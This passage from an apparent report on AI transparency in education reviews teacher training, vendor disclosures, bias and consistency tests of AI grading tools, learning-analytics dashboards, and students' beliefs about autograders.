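For Tier 3, the content of the training matters more than how many teachers have had it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* draws on a survey of 806 American teachers of grades 6 to 12. Education Week's coverage of the report says only 25% said their training covered what AI is and how it works, and 17% said it covered how to monitor and check AI systems. Government Technology adds that few had learned how to respond to biased or inaccurate outputs. Yet 61% said their school used student data for predictions such as who might drop out or who was ready for college.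 Many teachers therefore seem not to have learned how to question the predictions their schools use.

About seven in ten of the same teachers had received training on student data privacy, so schools can evidently train most of their staff on a technical subject. Privacy laws are much older than AI laws, which may be why the ed-tech experts in the British interviews knew the data-protection law but did not know of any ethics framework for AI in education.

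Much of the AI training is about saving time. Heubeck describes a Connecticut high school where leaders first showed teachers how to use AI for lesson planning, scheduling and emails to parents. The principal admitted that getting beyond efficiency was harder. Such sessions cover only the first of Tier 3's three training topics, how to use the system. They leave out its weaknesses and where it can go wrong.

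Teachers also need to know when their school doesn't want them to use AI, and few schools have told them. In February and March 2026, Gallup surveyed 2,069 teachers in American public schools about ten tasks for which they might use AI. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had formal guidance on at least one task, 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had none. On grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance at all. Of the teachers who did have guidance on grading and feedback, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI. Teachers without clear guidance are still responsible for the final decision, as Tier 3 requires, but have to work out alone when to trust the system.

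### Whether teachers can explain the tools

In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked teachers in late 2025 to explain in their own words what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. This tested their understanding more directly than a record of attendance could. The researchers excluded two of the 132 teachers who finished the survey because their answers appeared to be AI-generated.

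About 69% of the remaining 130 gave vague answers that mostly restated the question, for example that ChatGPT processes the instructions and produces text. Another 21.5% thought ChatGPT looked up the answer on the internet or in a database. Just under 5% said it learned the user's habits, and the same share used technical terms, often without explaining them. These answers suggest that very few could explain the system to somebody else, as Tier 3 requires.

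The result needs some qualification because the researchers found participants through their own professional contacts, and most taught in one province, West Java. Vague survey answers may also come from haste as well as ignorance. And ChatGPT can search the web, so the teachers who said it looks things up were partly right about some of its answers. Still, a teacher who believes that every answer comes from a database may trust an invented reference because it looks like a search result.

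A teacher may also know when to distrust a tool without knowing how it works. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had adopted MagicSchool AI, a generative tool for educators. A social studies teacher had seen ChatGPT get dates wrong and called it "a majority source" rather than a trusted one. A literacy teacher checked nearly everything before posting it.

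That kind of caution works when teachers can check the output against a source, such as a date against a textbook. To check a mark, a teacher has to mark the essay again, and nobody can check a dropout score on the day it appears. For these outputs, teachers depend much more on error rates and on knowing where the data are weak.

The teachers in this district did ask for information. One wanted detailed training on what generative AI is and how it works, and another suggested a single page saying when AI is useful and when it might be "too much or not appropriate for students". When MagicSchool first appeared, one teacher was not sure it was legitimate and wanted the district to be more open about what it was buying. This is encouraging compared with the British interviews, although the district's director of educational technology recruited the teachers by email, and most already used AI.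 The teachers also made their requests to the district, not the company. If the district doesn't pass their questions on when it buys software, developers could still truthfully say that schools never ask.

### When the teacher is the one using AI

When a teacher drafts a quiz with a chatbot, students cannot see how it was made. *From Prompt to Practice* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026), by Carol Damm and a colleague, proposes rules for this situation in higher education. It distinguishes documentation, the record staff keep for themselves and their institution, from disclosure, which is what they tell students and others. Under these rules, staff document and disclose more as the AI's share of the work grows.

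| Level of use | What the AI contributes | Record to keep | What to tell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Brainstorming or small edits | A short note and a saved chat log | Nothing |
| Moderate | Drafts of parts, such as quiz questions | The AI's version and the human revision | A note where the material appears |
| Significant | The basis of a major part, such as a lecture script | An edit log with reasons and checks | A disclosure in the course materials |
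| Comprehensive | Most of the material | Everything from the first prompt to the final version | The AI's role, its limits and how staff checked it |

The two kinds of transparency support each other. A student who reads that a lecturer reviewed the AI's quiz questions cannot check this, but a department could compare the saved versions to see what the lecturer changed.

Washington and Lee University has adapted the levels for its teachers in *A Framework for AI Transparency*, with sentences they can copy into a course page. Its version requires no action at the minimal level, although the original calls for a note and a saved chat log. This saves time but removes the evidence that the use was minimal. In one model sentence, the teacher says they have checked the material "to ensure absolute accuracy", which no teacher can promise. The sentence for comprehensive use is better, because in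 it the teacher warns students that AI tools have limitations and asks them to report anything odd.

In a short notice of the framework, the commentator Stephen Downes found the four levels "too limiting" and wanted people to describe their use of AI more precisely. Micallef and Petrovska (2026), in *Structuring Transparency*, make a similar criticism of the declarations that universities require from students. "I used GenAI" does not show what the tool did, so they propose different forms for different kinds of task. Asking students for that much detail while accepting a one-line notice from their lecturer would be inconsistent.

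A more serious weakness is that the levels measure how much of the material the AI produced, not how much its contribution matters to a student. They are designed for course materials and have no category for grading. Yet Damm and their co-author cite students who said undisclosed use of AI in grading made them less willing to explore AI or disclose their own use of it. If a teacher asks a chatbot whether a borderline essay should pass, the answer might be a single word. By volume that is minimal use, which requires no disclosure, but the student would surely want to know. Of the 339 American teachers in the Ipsos survey who had used AI for work, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback.

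Disclosure can also be uncomfortable for the teacher. One teacher told Dangol and colleagues that students said "You're cheating" when they saw ChatGPT on the screen. Another expected some parents to be very upset if they found out about the use of AI. Only 23% of the teachers in the Ipsos survey said their school had a formal policy on teachers' use of AI. Without one, a teacher who is open about using AI may face complaints that a less open colleague avoids, a risk that a common rule would at least spread among teachers.

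### Too much information

Teachers have little time, and dashboards can give them more information than they can use. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore chose to send teachers only the relevant information and provide the rest on request. Damm and a co-author also want disclosure to suit its audience. Students may need a clear statement of how staff used AI, while an accrediting body may need records of the whole process.

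The principle is sensible, but providing information "on request" only helps people who know what to request. Chaudhry and colleagues admit that users may not know which information would help them, and their interviews support this. If nobody asks, a company could follow the policy and never tell a teacher anything beyond the basics.

Sending teachers only the relevant information also conflicts with the tiers. Tier 3 includes everything in Tiers 1 and 2, so the people with the least technical background would need the most information. A counsellor, for example, would need the model's hyperparameters and weights as well as the plain-language explanation.

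One solution is to read the lower tiers as information that must be available to someone, though not necessarily to the counsellor. Chaudhry and colleagues come close to this reading when they discuss publishing a product's code. Most teachers could not use the code, but they might benefit indirectly if publication made developers more careful. This reading makes the tiers workable, but it also allows a system to count as transparent to a teacher who understands only part of it and relies on experts for the rest. That standard is weaker than the paper's definition of transparency.

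Giving teachers only the items that Tier 3 adds would not work either, because accuracy figures belong to Tier 2. A counsellor could receive plain explanations, a training session and the carbon footprint without learning how often the warnings were wrong. Companies would do better to choose information from any tier, based on the decisions each person has to make.

In *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, Issa and Romeike designed explanations for students using an AI tool that comments on reflective writing. They prepared short lessons on the techniques involved, a map of the system's parts, an overview of what happens to the data, and cards on ethics and limitations. They want computing teachers to translate the technical material for its audience. Their survey cannot show whether the materials worked. They report a sample of 18, but some first-round percentages are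 impossible with that number, so the groups before and after were probably different. The share of students worried about privacy was 60% before and 75% after, which might mean that the materials alarmed students or that they informed them.

A single page might be enough for the counsellor in Montana. It could give the share of last year's warnings at that school that proved right and name someone at the state office who can explain a strange score. The model's weights could go to a statistician with the time and training to check them.

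## What companies and researchers disclose

To write such a page, a school has to start with whatever the vendor has published. Several teams have measured how much is public by checking the available information about a set of products or research papers against a fixed list of questions. This method can't reveal what a company knows but hasn't published, but reviewers see much the same information as a school deciding what to buy.

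### Research papers up to 2022

*Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education* (Yan, Sha and colleagues, 2023) applied the Transparency Index's three tiers to 118 peer-reviewed studies of language models. These were left from 854 publications from 2017 to 2022, found through database searches, after duplicates, short papers and papers on other subjects were removed. Two researchers coded the same 20 studies until they agreed almost every time, then split the other 98 and checked each other's work. They judged that 109 studies reached at most Tier 1, which covers what AI specialists need to know, nine reached at most Tier 2, and none reached Tier 3, the level for educators and parents.

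Many of the 109 papers that reached at most Tier 1 would probably fail even that tier on a strict reading. Tier 1 includes the model's final weights and how the developers processed the data, but other researchers could have rebuilt only 11 of the 118 systems without asking the original team for help. Twelve teams had released their code but not their data, 20 had released their data but not their code, and 75 had released neither.

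Yan and colleagues were also generous in coding studies as Tier 2. They placed the nine studies there because people outside the research team had tried the system, for example by rating its questions or guessing which texts a person had written. They counted this as a form of human-in-the-loop involvement, although a student who fills in a survey about a chatbot makes no decisions. Most of these people also saw the system only after the researchers had built it, so they learned little about how it worked or where it was weak.

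The tiers are low partly because the research was at an early stage. In 89 of the 118 studies, the researchers were still experimenting with what the models could do, and only seven teams had tried a system in a real learning environment. Teams that had only compared models on a dataset had no teachers to inform. But researchers need consent from the day they start collecting data, and none of the teams that fine-tuned a model (trained an existing one further) on students' writing explained how they had obtained consent or protected the data.

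These results describe the field just before ChatGPT reached classrooms. BERT or one of its variants appeared in 109 of the studies (not necessarily the same 109), while only three used GPT-3. BERT is an older language model that researchers can download and adjust.

### Four reviews of company websites

Many products now sold to schools rely on commercial models that the vendor cannot download. The largest review of what the makers of these products publish comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. In *Opening the Book*, Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur (2025) assess public information from more than 100 education technology companies against eight elements of transparency. Each element is worth up to two points, so a company can score from 0 to 16.

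In a study in the journal *AI & Society*, Hasan analysed what the websites of 20 generative AI tools for teachers disclosed. Hasan chose the tools after searching education blogs and websites. The consulting firm OwnYourAI's summary, *Hard to find, harder to understand*, gives the counts.

For *What's Out There?* (2026), Circi, Abeysinghe and colleagues at the American Institutes for Research had three experts code each teacher-facing tool independently and then settle their differences. The experts recorded what the tool was for, how much the teacher had to do, and whether it had any transparency features. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by the curriculum reviewer EdReports, covers four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three companies that began as digital firms. EdReports listed each company's public claims about its AI and looked for supporting evidence, without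 giving scores.

These reviews don't show how common a practice is across the whole market. Tools that bloggers recommend are probably better known than most, and EdReports calls its review of ten companies a snapshot. The reviewers also looked for different things, so agreement between them is more informative than any single percentage.

Companies in the Center for Democracy & Technology's review scored an average of 4 out of 16. Across the eight elements, zero was the most common score for 65% of the companies, according to Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education*. Route Fifty also gives the averages for four elements, which leaves about 1.6 points of the overall average for the other four. That is roughly 0.4 each, although individual averages could be somewhat higher or lower.

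| Element | Closest requirement in the index | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|---:|
| Use and context limits | Algorithmic | 1.2 |
| Information accessibility | None in particular | 0.7 |
| Underlying AI models | Algorithmic | roughly 0.4 |
| Training data and methods | Data and algorithmic | roughly 0.4 |
| Domain adaptation (fitting a general model to education) | Data and algorithmic | roughly 0.4 |
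| Data governance | Data | roughly 0.4 |
| Testing and evaluation | Algorithmic and implementation | 0.28 |
| Governance structures | Implementation | 0.26 |

Use limits and accessibility account for 1.9 of the average company's 4 points. Without them, the average falls to about 2 points out of a possible 12. Quay-de la Vallee told Route Fifty that both overlap with marketing. A company has to explain what its product is for to sell it, and it wants customers to find that explanation easily.

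### The gaps under each requirement

**Data transparency.** None of the 20 tools in Hasan's sample disclosed its training data or training procedures. Several companies promised not to use teachers' data for further training. That promise is welcome, but it covers only data that schools will supply in future, not the data already used to train the model. Privacy policies have a similar limit. A head teacher could read a thorough one and still not know whose essays, if any, a grading tool was trained on. EdReports found that three of the ten companies in its sample gave concrete details, such as what data they collect and with whom they share it. Six had general privacy statements, only two of which mentioned AI. Privacy law requires companies to publish some of this information, which may be why they publish more about how they protect data than about where their training data came from.

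**Algorithmic transparency.** Companies do somewhat better here, at least in naming the model. Of the 20 tools in Hasan's sample, nine listed GPT or OpenAI's API, nine used several models, and two didn't mention a model. But "GPT" covers many models released over several years, and a school that doesn't know the version can't look up how it performed in tests. Only four of the 20 websites gave any details of what generative AI is or how it produces content. Seven carried clear warnings about possible weaknesses. The rest had no warning or put it in the legal terms, where few teachers would look.

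EdReports found less openness about models among the publishers it reviewed. Most of their product pages implied that the AI was the company's own, but privacy policies or technical documents sometimes showed that the model was licensed. None of the companies that made tutoring and writing-support tools clearly named the underlying model on their sites. The difference may be because start-ups selling to teachers can use the GPT name in their advertising, whereas established publishers rely on their own reputations. Circi and colleagues found that many sites required users to sign up before they could read the details.

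**Implementation transparency.** Testing and governance were the two lowest-scoring elements in the Center for Democracy & Technology's review. Governance included things such as advisory boards, ways of collecting customers' feedback, and policies on ethical use. The two 2026 reviews had similar findings. Circi and colleagues found no independent evidence that most of the tools worked, and they found that marketing relied heavily on anecdotes and testimonials. Only one of the ten companies in the EdReports review cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected students' results. Others cited research on an older product, often from before the company added any AI, and some put that research on the page advertising the AI version.

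All ten companies also said in some form that their AI supports teachers and does not replace them. Some had built in checks by a person, but EdReports could not tell whether all had. Most of the tools that Circi and colleagues coded combine at least two uses, such as lesson planning and grading, and some have four or more. Good results for the lesson planner would be very little evidence of how well the grader works, so a company would need to publish tests for each use.

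Disclosure is lowest for training data, at 0 out of 20. Among the facts that a company could disclose by itself, however, companies disclose those about implementation least. A vendor that did not train the model may have no data records to publish, but it can always find out how its own product behaves in a school.

### Products that run on another company's model

Suppose a firm sells an essay grader that runs on GPT. The firm never handles the text the model learned from. When a teacher pastes in an essay, the firm's software adds a prompt, which contains written instructions such as the marking criteria and tone, and sends both to OpenAI's computers. The model produces a score and comments, which the software displays under the firm's logo.

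The firm therefore can't properly answer most of the index's data questions, such as whether the writers of the training text consented, how well the text represents the pupils at a particular school, or who labelled it. There may never have been a set of marked essays to train the tool on, since a general-purpose model, unlike a conventional autograder, needs only instructions to start grading. The firm also can't say which markers' prejudices the tool has absorbed.

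Model makers publish more than the firms that build on their models, but most of it isn't about training data. OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards, long reports on what a model can do, how it performed in safety tests and what risks remain. These describe the training data only in broad terms. European Union law now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A school is unlikely to learn from either document how much of the training data was written by 12-year-olds or by learners of English. Some companies release a model's weights, but nobody can identify the sources of the training text from them. A system card would still be a start for an ed-tech expert. The websites in Hasan's sample didn't direct teachers to the model makers for this information, though a vendor could easily add a link.

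The vendor controls everything it adds to the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology treats this as a separate element, called domain adaptation. According to EdReports, companies usually adapt a licensed model by fine-tuning it or putting restrictions around it, and few disclose which method they use or how well it works. A vendor could also publish its prompt, the exact version of the model and the date of each change.

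Products that use several models are harder to document. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025) reports that MagicSchool, the teachers' tool from the interviews by Dangol and colleagues, divides a task into parts and assigns them to different models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The teacher sees a single finished document, and if a paragraph in it is wrong, the models' system cards won't show which model wrote it.

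Testing the finished product can make up for some of the missing data records. A vendor that can't find out how much writing by English learners went into the model can have the grader score several hundred of their essays and compare the results with experienced teachers' scores. If the grader consistently marks the essays too low, the school has learned what it most needed to know about representation bias. For these products, testing is often the only way to answer a question about data, and it is also what companies disclose least.

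### What a missing document means

A company can score zero for testing either because it tested its product but didn't publish the results or because it never tested it. Quay-de la Vallee raised both possibilities with Route Fifty and pointed out that a company that hasn't tested its tool in any meaningful way has nothing to be transparent about. Reviewers who rely on public information can't tell which explanation applies, but a school can try to find out by asking for the results before it signs a contract. A company that has them can share them in confidence.

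Smith and colleagues at Georgetown University examined companies whose products Colorado schools use, to see how ready they were for the state's AI law. From about 20 companies, they chose eight that had published enough to analyse, two each from student safety, feedback, prediction and special education. The sample therefore favours the more open companies. Even so, the relevant facts were scattered across blogs, policies, government websites and video transcripts. The researchers concluded that several of the companies were well placed to meet the law's disclosure requirements.

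One of the eight was Verkada, whose security cameras let staff search recordings by typing a description of a person. In its published moderation policy for these searches, Verkada says that it chose not to train its models to identify sensitive characteristics and that it blocks a list of prohibited terms. In a demonstration the researchers watched, a Verkada representative typed search terms that mentioned skin colour, and the system returned matching images. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the version sold to schools might have blocked the search, but a school that had read only the policy would have had no reason to check whether it did.

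The researchers could use the special-education tools, so they tested those directly. In the United States, a student who qualifies for special education has an individualised education plan, a legally binding document that sets goals and lists the support the school must provide. The researchers generated 200 plans from 20 prompts, each describing a student with a different disability. They kept the description of the disability and behaviour the same and varied the student's gender, race, school level and religion.

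MagicSchool's plans were less individualized than they should be. A typical goal states how often the student must succeed at a task, and the tool set that figure at 80% in 87% of the plans for physical disabilities, 90% of those for learning disabilities and 88% of those for mental health conditions. Nothing in the prompts suggested 80%. Teachers often write 80% too, and the model may have learned this figure from them, but a teacher who knows the child can at least see when it is wrong. The tool did suggest suitable support for each disability, such as help with reading and writing for dyslexia.

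Some plans also differed by gender. In one pair of plans for dyslexia, the girl's goal was to plan and write paragraphs using graphic organisers, while the boy's was to read aloud with 90% accuracy. This is weak evidence of bias, because generative tools often produce different text from the same prompt, and two plans for two boys might have differed just as much. To show bias, researchers need to collect many plans for each group and compare the groups as a whole.

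Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, made a comparison of that kind for its risk assessment *AI Teacher Assistants*. CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* reports that the testers had AI tools write behaviour plans for 50 white and 50 Black students, and that the plans from Google's Gemini and from MagicSchool differed between the two groups. A teacher who asks for one plan for one child can't see such a difference.

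Google told Education Week that it had turned off a shortcut for generating behaviour strategies in Google Classroom while it looked into the concerns, and that it uses "rigorous testing and monitoring" to find bias. MagicSchool said it could not replicate the findings. A school cannot check either company's claims without the prompts, the model versions and the results of the company's own tests.

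### An essay that scored 1 and 14

The German company Fobizz sells AI tools to schools and says that more than 500,000 teachers use its service. Three German states have bought licences, and Rhineland-Palatinate pays €1.75 million a year, according to *38C3*, heise online's report from a computer-security congress where researchers presented a test of the company's grading assistant. For *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, Muehlhoff and Henningsen (2024) submitted the same student texts to the assistant several times. The scores for one unchanged text ranged from 1 to 14 points. Muehlhoff compared the grading to rolling dice, because a teacher who disliked a score could press a button and get another.

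The tool also often missed false statements. When the researchers revised a text following the tool's advice, its feedback still listed faults unless they had used ChatGPT to make the revisions. In May 2025, members of the state parliament asked the Bremen Senate about the study. The Senate's answer, *KI-Korrekturhilfe von Fobizz bei Evaluation durchgefallen* (2025), listed among the main findings that the tool did not reliably recognise nonsense submissions.

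Even perfect data records would not have shown a school that the mark depended on which of the grader's attempts the teacher kept. Any teacher can find this out without inside knowledge by pasting the same essay into the grader ten times and writing down the scores. This takes a few minutes and is one of the few checks a school can do by itself.

Disclosing the prompt might have helped outsiders tell whether the erratic scores came from poor instructions or from the model itself. The prompt belonged to Fobizz, so the company could not have blamed a model maker for withholding it. Fobizz changed the prompt soon after the study came out but declined to show the researchers the original, heise online reports. Because of the change, the published results did not necessarily apply to the version teachers were now using.

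Later tests suggest that the problem went beyond one company's prompt. *Automated Grading with AI?* (Mühlhoff and Quägwer, 2026), a follow-up involving one of the same researchers, examined two more German tools, FelloFish and Edaira. For identical texts and unchanged criteria, the largest gap between scores was 24 percentage points in FelloFish and 35 in Edaira, according to *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (Mühlhoff, 2026), a reply to critics. These are the worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical score varies. A vendor could show this by publishing the average spread over many essays, along with the same figure for human markers, who also disagree with one another.

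Mühlhoff and Quägwer also found that the tools tended to give higher scores to students who copied the suggested wording exactly than to students who made an equivalent improvement in their own words, a pattern that is harder for a teacher to notice. They concluded that such tools can at most support a teacher who supervises them critically. That supervision may use up most of the time the tool saves.

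### New ways to rate products

Several organisations now want to rate AI products for schools so that each school does not have to investigate every product itself. In May 2026, Boston University's education school (BU Wheelock) and the Just Horizons Alliance, a non-profit research organisation, launched the AI Ethics Index for K–12 Education, which covers American schooling from kindergarten through high school. BU Wheelock's *Evaluating AI Use in Schools* describes the index as a way to judge whether tools are safe, effective and beneficial for learning, but does not explain how it will score them. Those aims go well beyond disclosure, so the index's value will depend on the quality of its testing.

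The standards body 1EdTech has a rubric on generative AI and data for vendors to fill in. It also offers wording that a district can paste into a call for bids to require every bidder to complete the rubric. This helps with a problem from the British interviews, where developers made little effort to be transparent because schools never asked. The district also no longer needs an expert who knows what to ask. But vendors are describing their own products, and a company could complete a form about privacy and data without revealing that it has never checked whether its scores are stable.

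Other schemes rely on outside reviewers. The non-profit Digital Promise certifies products for reducing bias, being open about data and labelling AI content, but it does not assess whether they help students learn. Common Sense Media had reviewed the learning value of more than 2,800 products before it paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on AI risks. EdReports sees the same shift across the field and found no standard way to compare the teaching quality of AI features. Two newer programmes, one run by Accelerate and the other based at Boston University, pair developers with independent researchers who study whether a tool works.

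Such studies are slow, and the products keep changing. A vendor can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, and the company that supplies the model can replace it with a newer one. A rating based on tests should therefore name the version tested and lapse when the model or prompt changes, until someone repeats the tests.

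## How learning-analytics feedback becomes a black box for learners

A student who finds an amber flag on a course page usually has no information beyond the flag itself, whereas a school can ask a vendor for test results before signing a contract. Such flags come from learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning. Its supporters wanted to make learning itself less of a black box. A lecturer can't see what 300 students do between classes, but a course website can record when each of them opened the reading. *Empowering learners with personalised learning approaches?* (Tsai, Perrotta and Gašević, 2020) describes making learning visible as one of the field's main goals, and notes that critics now want the software to be open to the same scrutiny. Students may not be able to see how the university reached its conclusions about them,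 even though it now sees more of what they do.

### From a click to a coloured flag

The Open University, a British distance-learning university, has a dashboard that shows tutors their students' activity and predicted results. For *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard*, Rets, Herodotou and colleagues (2021) showed the dashboard to students for the first time. They interviewed 21 people on a business course while each looked at their own data.

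The feedback starts as a log of mouse clicks on the course website, to which the university adds the marks for each assignment. Clicks don't show what a student learned. One student saw a count of 185 clicks and asked, "Is it like I got a stuck mouse or something?" Others said that people click around while watching television, or that a high count might only mean a student was bad with computers. Some preferred books and printed notes, which produce no clicks.

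Software then adds up the week's clicks and plots the total as "engagement", next to the course average. The label doesn't show how the figure is defined, so most people would take a fall in engagement to mean a loss of interest, when it might mean a week spent with a printed textbook. Data transparency would correct this by requiring the university to explain what the log records, what it misses, how clicks become "engagement" and who is included in the average. Some of the students were surprised and relieved to find themselves above average. About a third of the 2,408 people on this course withdrew before the end, and if the average included people who had already stopped studying, many of those still working would come out above it.

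Next, a model predicts whether the student will submit the next assignment and what grade it will get. The student can no longer tell how much each item of data counted or how often such predictions are wrong. Algorithmic transparency covers the weighting, and a model card would supply the error rate. The Open University's dashboard partly explains each prediction by listing the factors that contributed most, such as a low previous mark or little activity before the deadline, but it leaves out the rest. A 47-year-old student from an ethnic minority said it would be upsetting if the algorithm had lowered her predicted marks because of her background. With a full list of inputs, she could have checked whether that was possible.

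The dashboard then turns the prediction into a colour. Predicted scores below 40 are red, those from 40 to 54 are amber, and higher ones are green. Students predicted not to submit are also shown as red. Red therefore covers both a student who may hand in a failing essay and one who may hand in nothing, although the first needs help with the subject and the second may need an extension. This dashboard also gives the predicted grade band, but a traffic light alone would not distinguish the two cases. To make the difference clear, the university would have to disclose the thresholds and what each colour combines, which is again algorithmic transparency.

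Students who see the flag have to work out what it is for. One student, whose actual mark was higher than predicted, said she felt "undersold", as though the university didn't believe she could succeed. The university may have meant the prediction only as a prompt for her tutor. With implementation transparency, she would know who else sees the flag and what they are supposed to do about it.

Finally, the student acts on the flag or ignores it. Several students said they would respond to a drop in their engagement by spending more time on the course website. That would raise the click count, and perhaps the prediction, whether or not they learned anything. Only monitoring can show whether acting on a flag improves results, so this too is a matter of implementation transparency. Students who are never told the findings can't know whether the advice is worth following.

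### What the distance learners wanted

The most popular feature was a study recommender, still in development, which suggested course material to read next. The least popular was a graph that placed each student among "similar" classmates. Most students needed the interviewer to explain the graph, and even then they saw little use in it because it didn't show how those classmates studied or why some had fallen behind.

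Students who questioned the accuracy of the rest of the dashboard had an average age of 46, while those who readily accepted it averaged 26. Students who went on to pass with distinction tended to say they already knew what it showed, and one of them wanted "advice on how to get better", not just numbers. Students with middling marks found the comparison with classmates more useful, especially because they studied alone at home.

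None of the 21 students in the study objected to the university collecting their data, and some wanted it to collect more, such as hours of offline study. Rets and colleagues suggest that the university's early adoption of clear ethical principles may explain this. The sample may also explain it. Only 3% of the 678 students invited took part. Two-thirds of them passed with distinction, compared with 14% of the whole course, and only one failed. The study therefore included almost no students who had reason to fear a red flag. Such students may also be less likely to look at a dashboard. In a Belgian study that Rets and colleagues cite, 56% of students with very good progress opened their dashboard after an invitation, compared with 35% of those with low progress.

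### Consent and autonomy

Tsai and colleagues found more unease at a British campus university. They held six focus groups with 26 students and five with 18 teaching staff. The university had only begun to adopt learning analytics, and only one student had experience of it, so participants discussed existing uses of data and what they expected to happen next.

The students had agreed to share data when they enrolled, but they didn't see this as a real choice. "You have to agree to share this data otherwise you wouldn't enrol", one said. They didn't know who could see the data or what the university did with it. Some were equally unsure what happened to their course feedback forms, and one wondered whether anybody read them. Longer privacy notices wouldn't have helped much. Tsai and colleagues point out that a student trying to finish enrolling may sensibly decide that the risk of sharing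 the data is too small to justify reading a long policy.

Staff were more worried than students about opaque algorithms. One said that cleverer algorithms were harder to see into and therefore more dangerous. Another described being caught between students who demanded more information and analytics whose results had no clear connection to what students were doing on the course. If staff can't explain a result, publishing it more widely won't help students understand it.

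Students and staff also disagreed about student autonomy. Students accepted responsibility for their learning but wanted guidance, and one said that freedom sometimes "just makes you lost". Several lecturers feared spoon-feeding students. One argued that the freedom to fail on your own is part of university education, and another didn't want analytics to make every student behave the same way "to satisfy an algorithm".

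The distance learners who planned to spend more time on the website suggest that this last fear is realistic. Publishing the formula for engagement could encourage students to game it, as they might pad essays for an autograder, but hiding it would leave honest students guessing what a low figure meant. A measure that is hard to raise without learning, such as answers to short practice questions, would be better.

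Tsai and colleagues also ask how far students' agency depends on being less visible. A student who prefers to do nothing for two weeks and then catch up can do so more easily if no tutor is watching a graph of their declining activity. A student might understand the system perfectly and still want to be left alone, so transparency can't replace the right to opt out.

*Ethical concerns and suggested mitigation strategies related to student-facing learning analytics dashboards* (Havinen, Dang and Rousi, 2026) reviews 11 articles and groups the problems under privacy, lack of transparency and fairness, misuse of power, side effects of predictions, and restricted autonomy. For example, a prediction of poor results might discourage a weak student, while a strong student who is ahead of expectations might ease off. The review can't show how common these effects are, because its database search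 required a word such as "ethics" or "ethical" and so favoured articles that raised concerns. It is more useful on remedies, some of which have drawbacks or limits. Letting students customise a dashboard gives them more control, but may leave some with better learning opportunities than others. Making privacy information easier to find doesn't help a student who never reads it.

### Guessing how an autograder works

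At the Open University, the marks in the log come from tutors. When an autograder assigns the marks, students also have to work out how it reached them. People who use a system that hasn't been explained to them tend to form a "folk theory", an informal account of how it works drawn from their own experience and from each other.

In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) studied these theories in an introductory programming course with about 600 students at the University of Illinois. On some homework and exam questions, students had to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. The autograder was trained on hand-marked answers from earlier students. It used logistic regression, like Montana's early-warning system, and gave positive or negative weights to single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Students saw whether it had accepted their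 answer, along with some sample correct answers. The instructor had told them that it used natural language processing and was "not bulletproof".

The researchers analysed 49 survey responses and interviewed 22 other students. More than three-quarters of participants thought the autograder looked for keywords. This was partly right, since individual words did count. But only one interviewee suggested that some expressions might count against an answer, and only one mentioned that the autograder used past students' answers.

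A partly correct theory of how an autograder works can still lead to a bad strategy. One interviewee believed that an answer needed enough keywords to pass a threshold, so wrote long answers to include more of them. There was a threshold, but longer answers usually scored lower, and the extra words may have carried negative weights. This is the study's only clear case of a harmful strategy, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Other strategies may have worked but had little to do with programming. Half of the interviewees thought the autograder preferred technical terms to everyday ones, and four tried to memorise sample answers or keywords. One interviewee who felt she understood the code called the exercise "a guessing game".

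Students were also wrong about the autograder's mistakes. The researchers asked 70 of the participants to estimate four probabilities and compared their average answers with the real figures.

| Probability | Actual | Students' average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The autograder rejects a correct answer | 10% | 48% |
| The autograder accepts a wrong answer | 15% | 17% |
| An accepted answer is correct | 76% | 85% |
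| A rejected answer is wrong | 94% | 55% |

The actual figures are consistent with each other if about 35% of the answers were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, about 350 would then be correct and 650 wrong. The autograder would reject about 35 of the correct ones and accept about 98 of the wrong ones. On these figures, mistakes in students' favour were nearly three times as common as mistakes against them, although 90% of the students thought mistakes against them were more common.

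Complaints probably explain part of this, because students who believed they had lost marks unfairly posted on the course forum, while hardly anyone complains about an undeserved mark. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 had never considered that the autograder might accept a wrong answer. Students may also have mistaken fair rejections for errors. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, by Azad, Chen and colleagues, describes an exam with this kind of autograder, in which students could compare their answers with correct solutions. According to Hsu and colleagues, the appeals from that work suggested that students couldn't reliably tell when the autograder was wrong.

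Students who gave higher estimates of wrongful rejection were more likely to call the system unfair and to be dissatisfied with it in exams. The researchers call their statistics exploratory, and some students may have given higher estimates because they were annoyed. Opinions may also have changed since, as *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) found more trust in autograders than earlier studies had. Most of this evidence comes from universities, but *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 19 school teachers in which students liked the immediate feedback and were sceptical of grading by AI alone.

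At Illinois, some interviewees wanted staff to double-check the autograder's decisions in exams. Staff were already regrading every exam answer it rejected, whether or not the student appealed, but they hadn't announced this. The regrading largely dealt with the students' concern, and one sentence telling them about it, a simple form of implementation transparency, might have reassured them more than an explanation of the algorithm.

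### Mistakes in the student's favour

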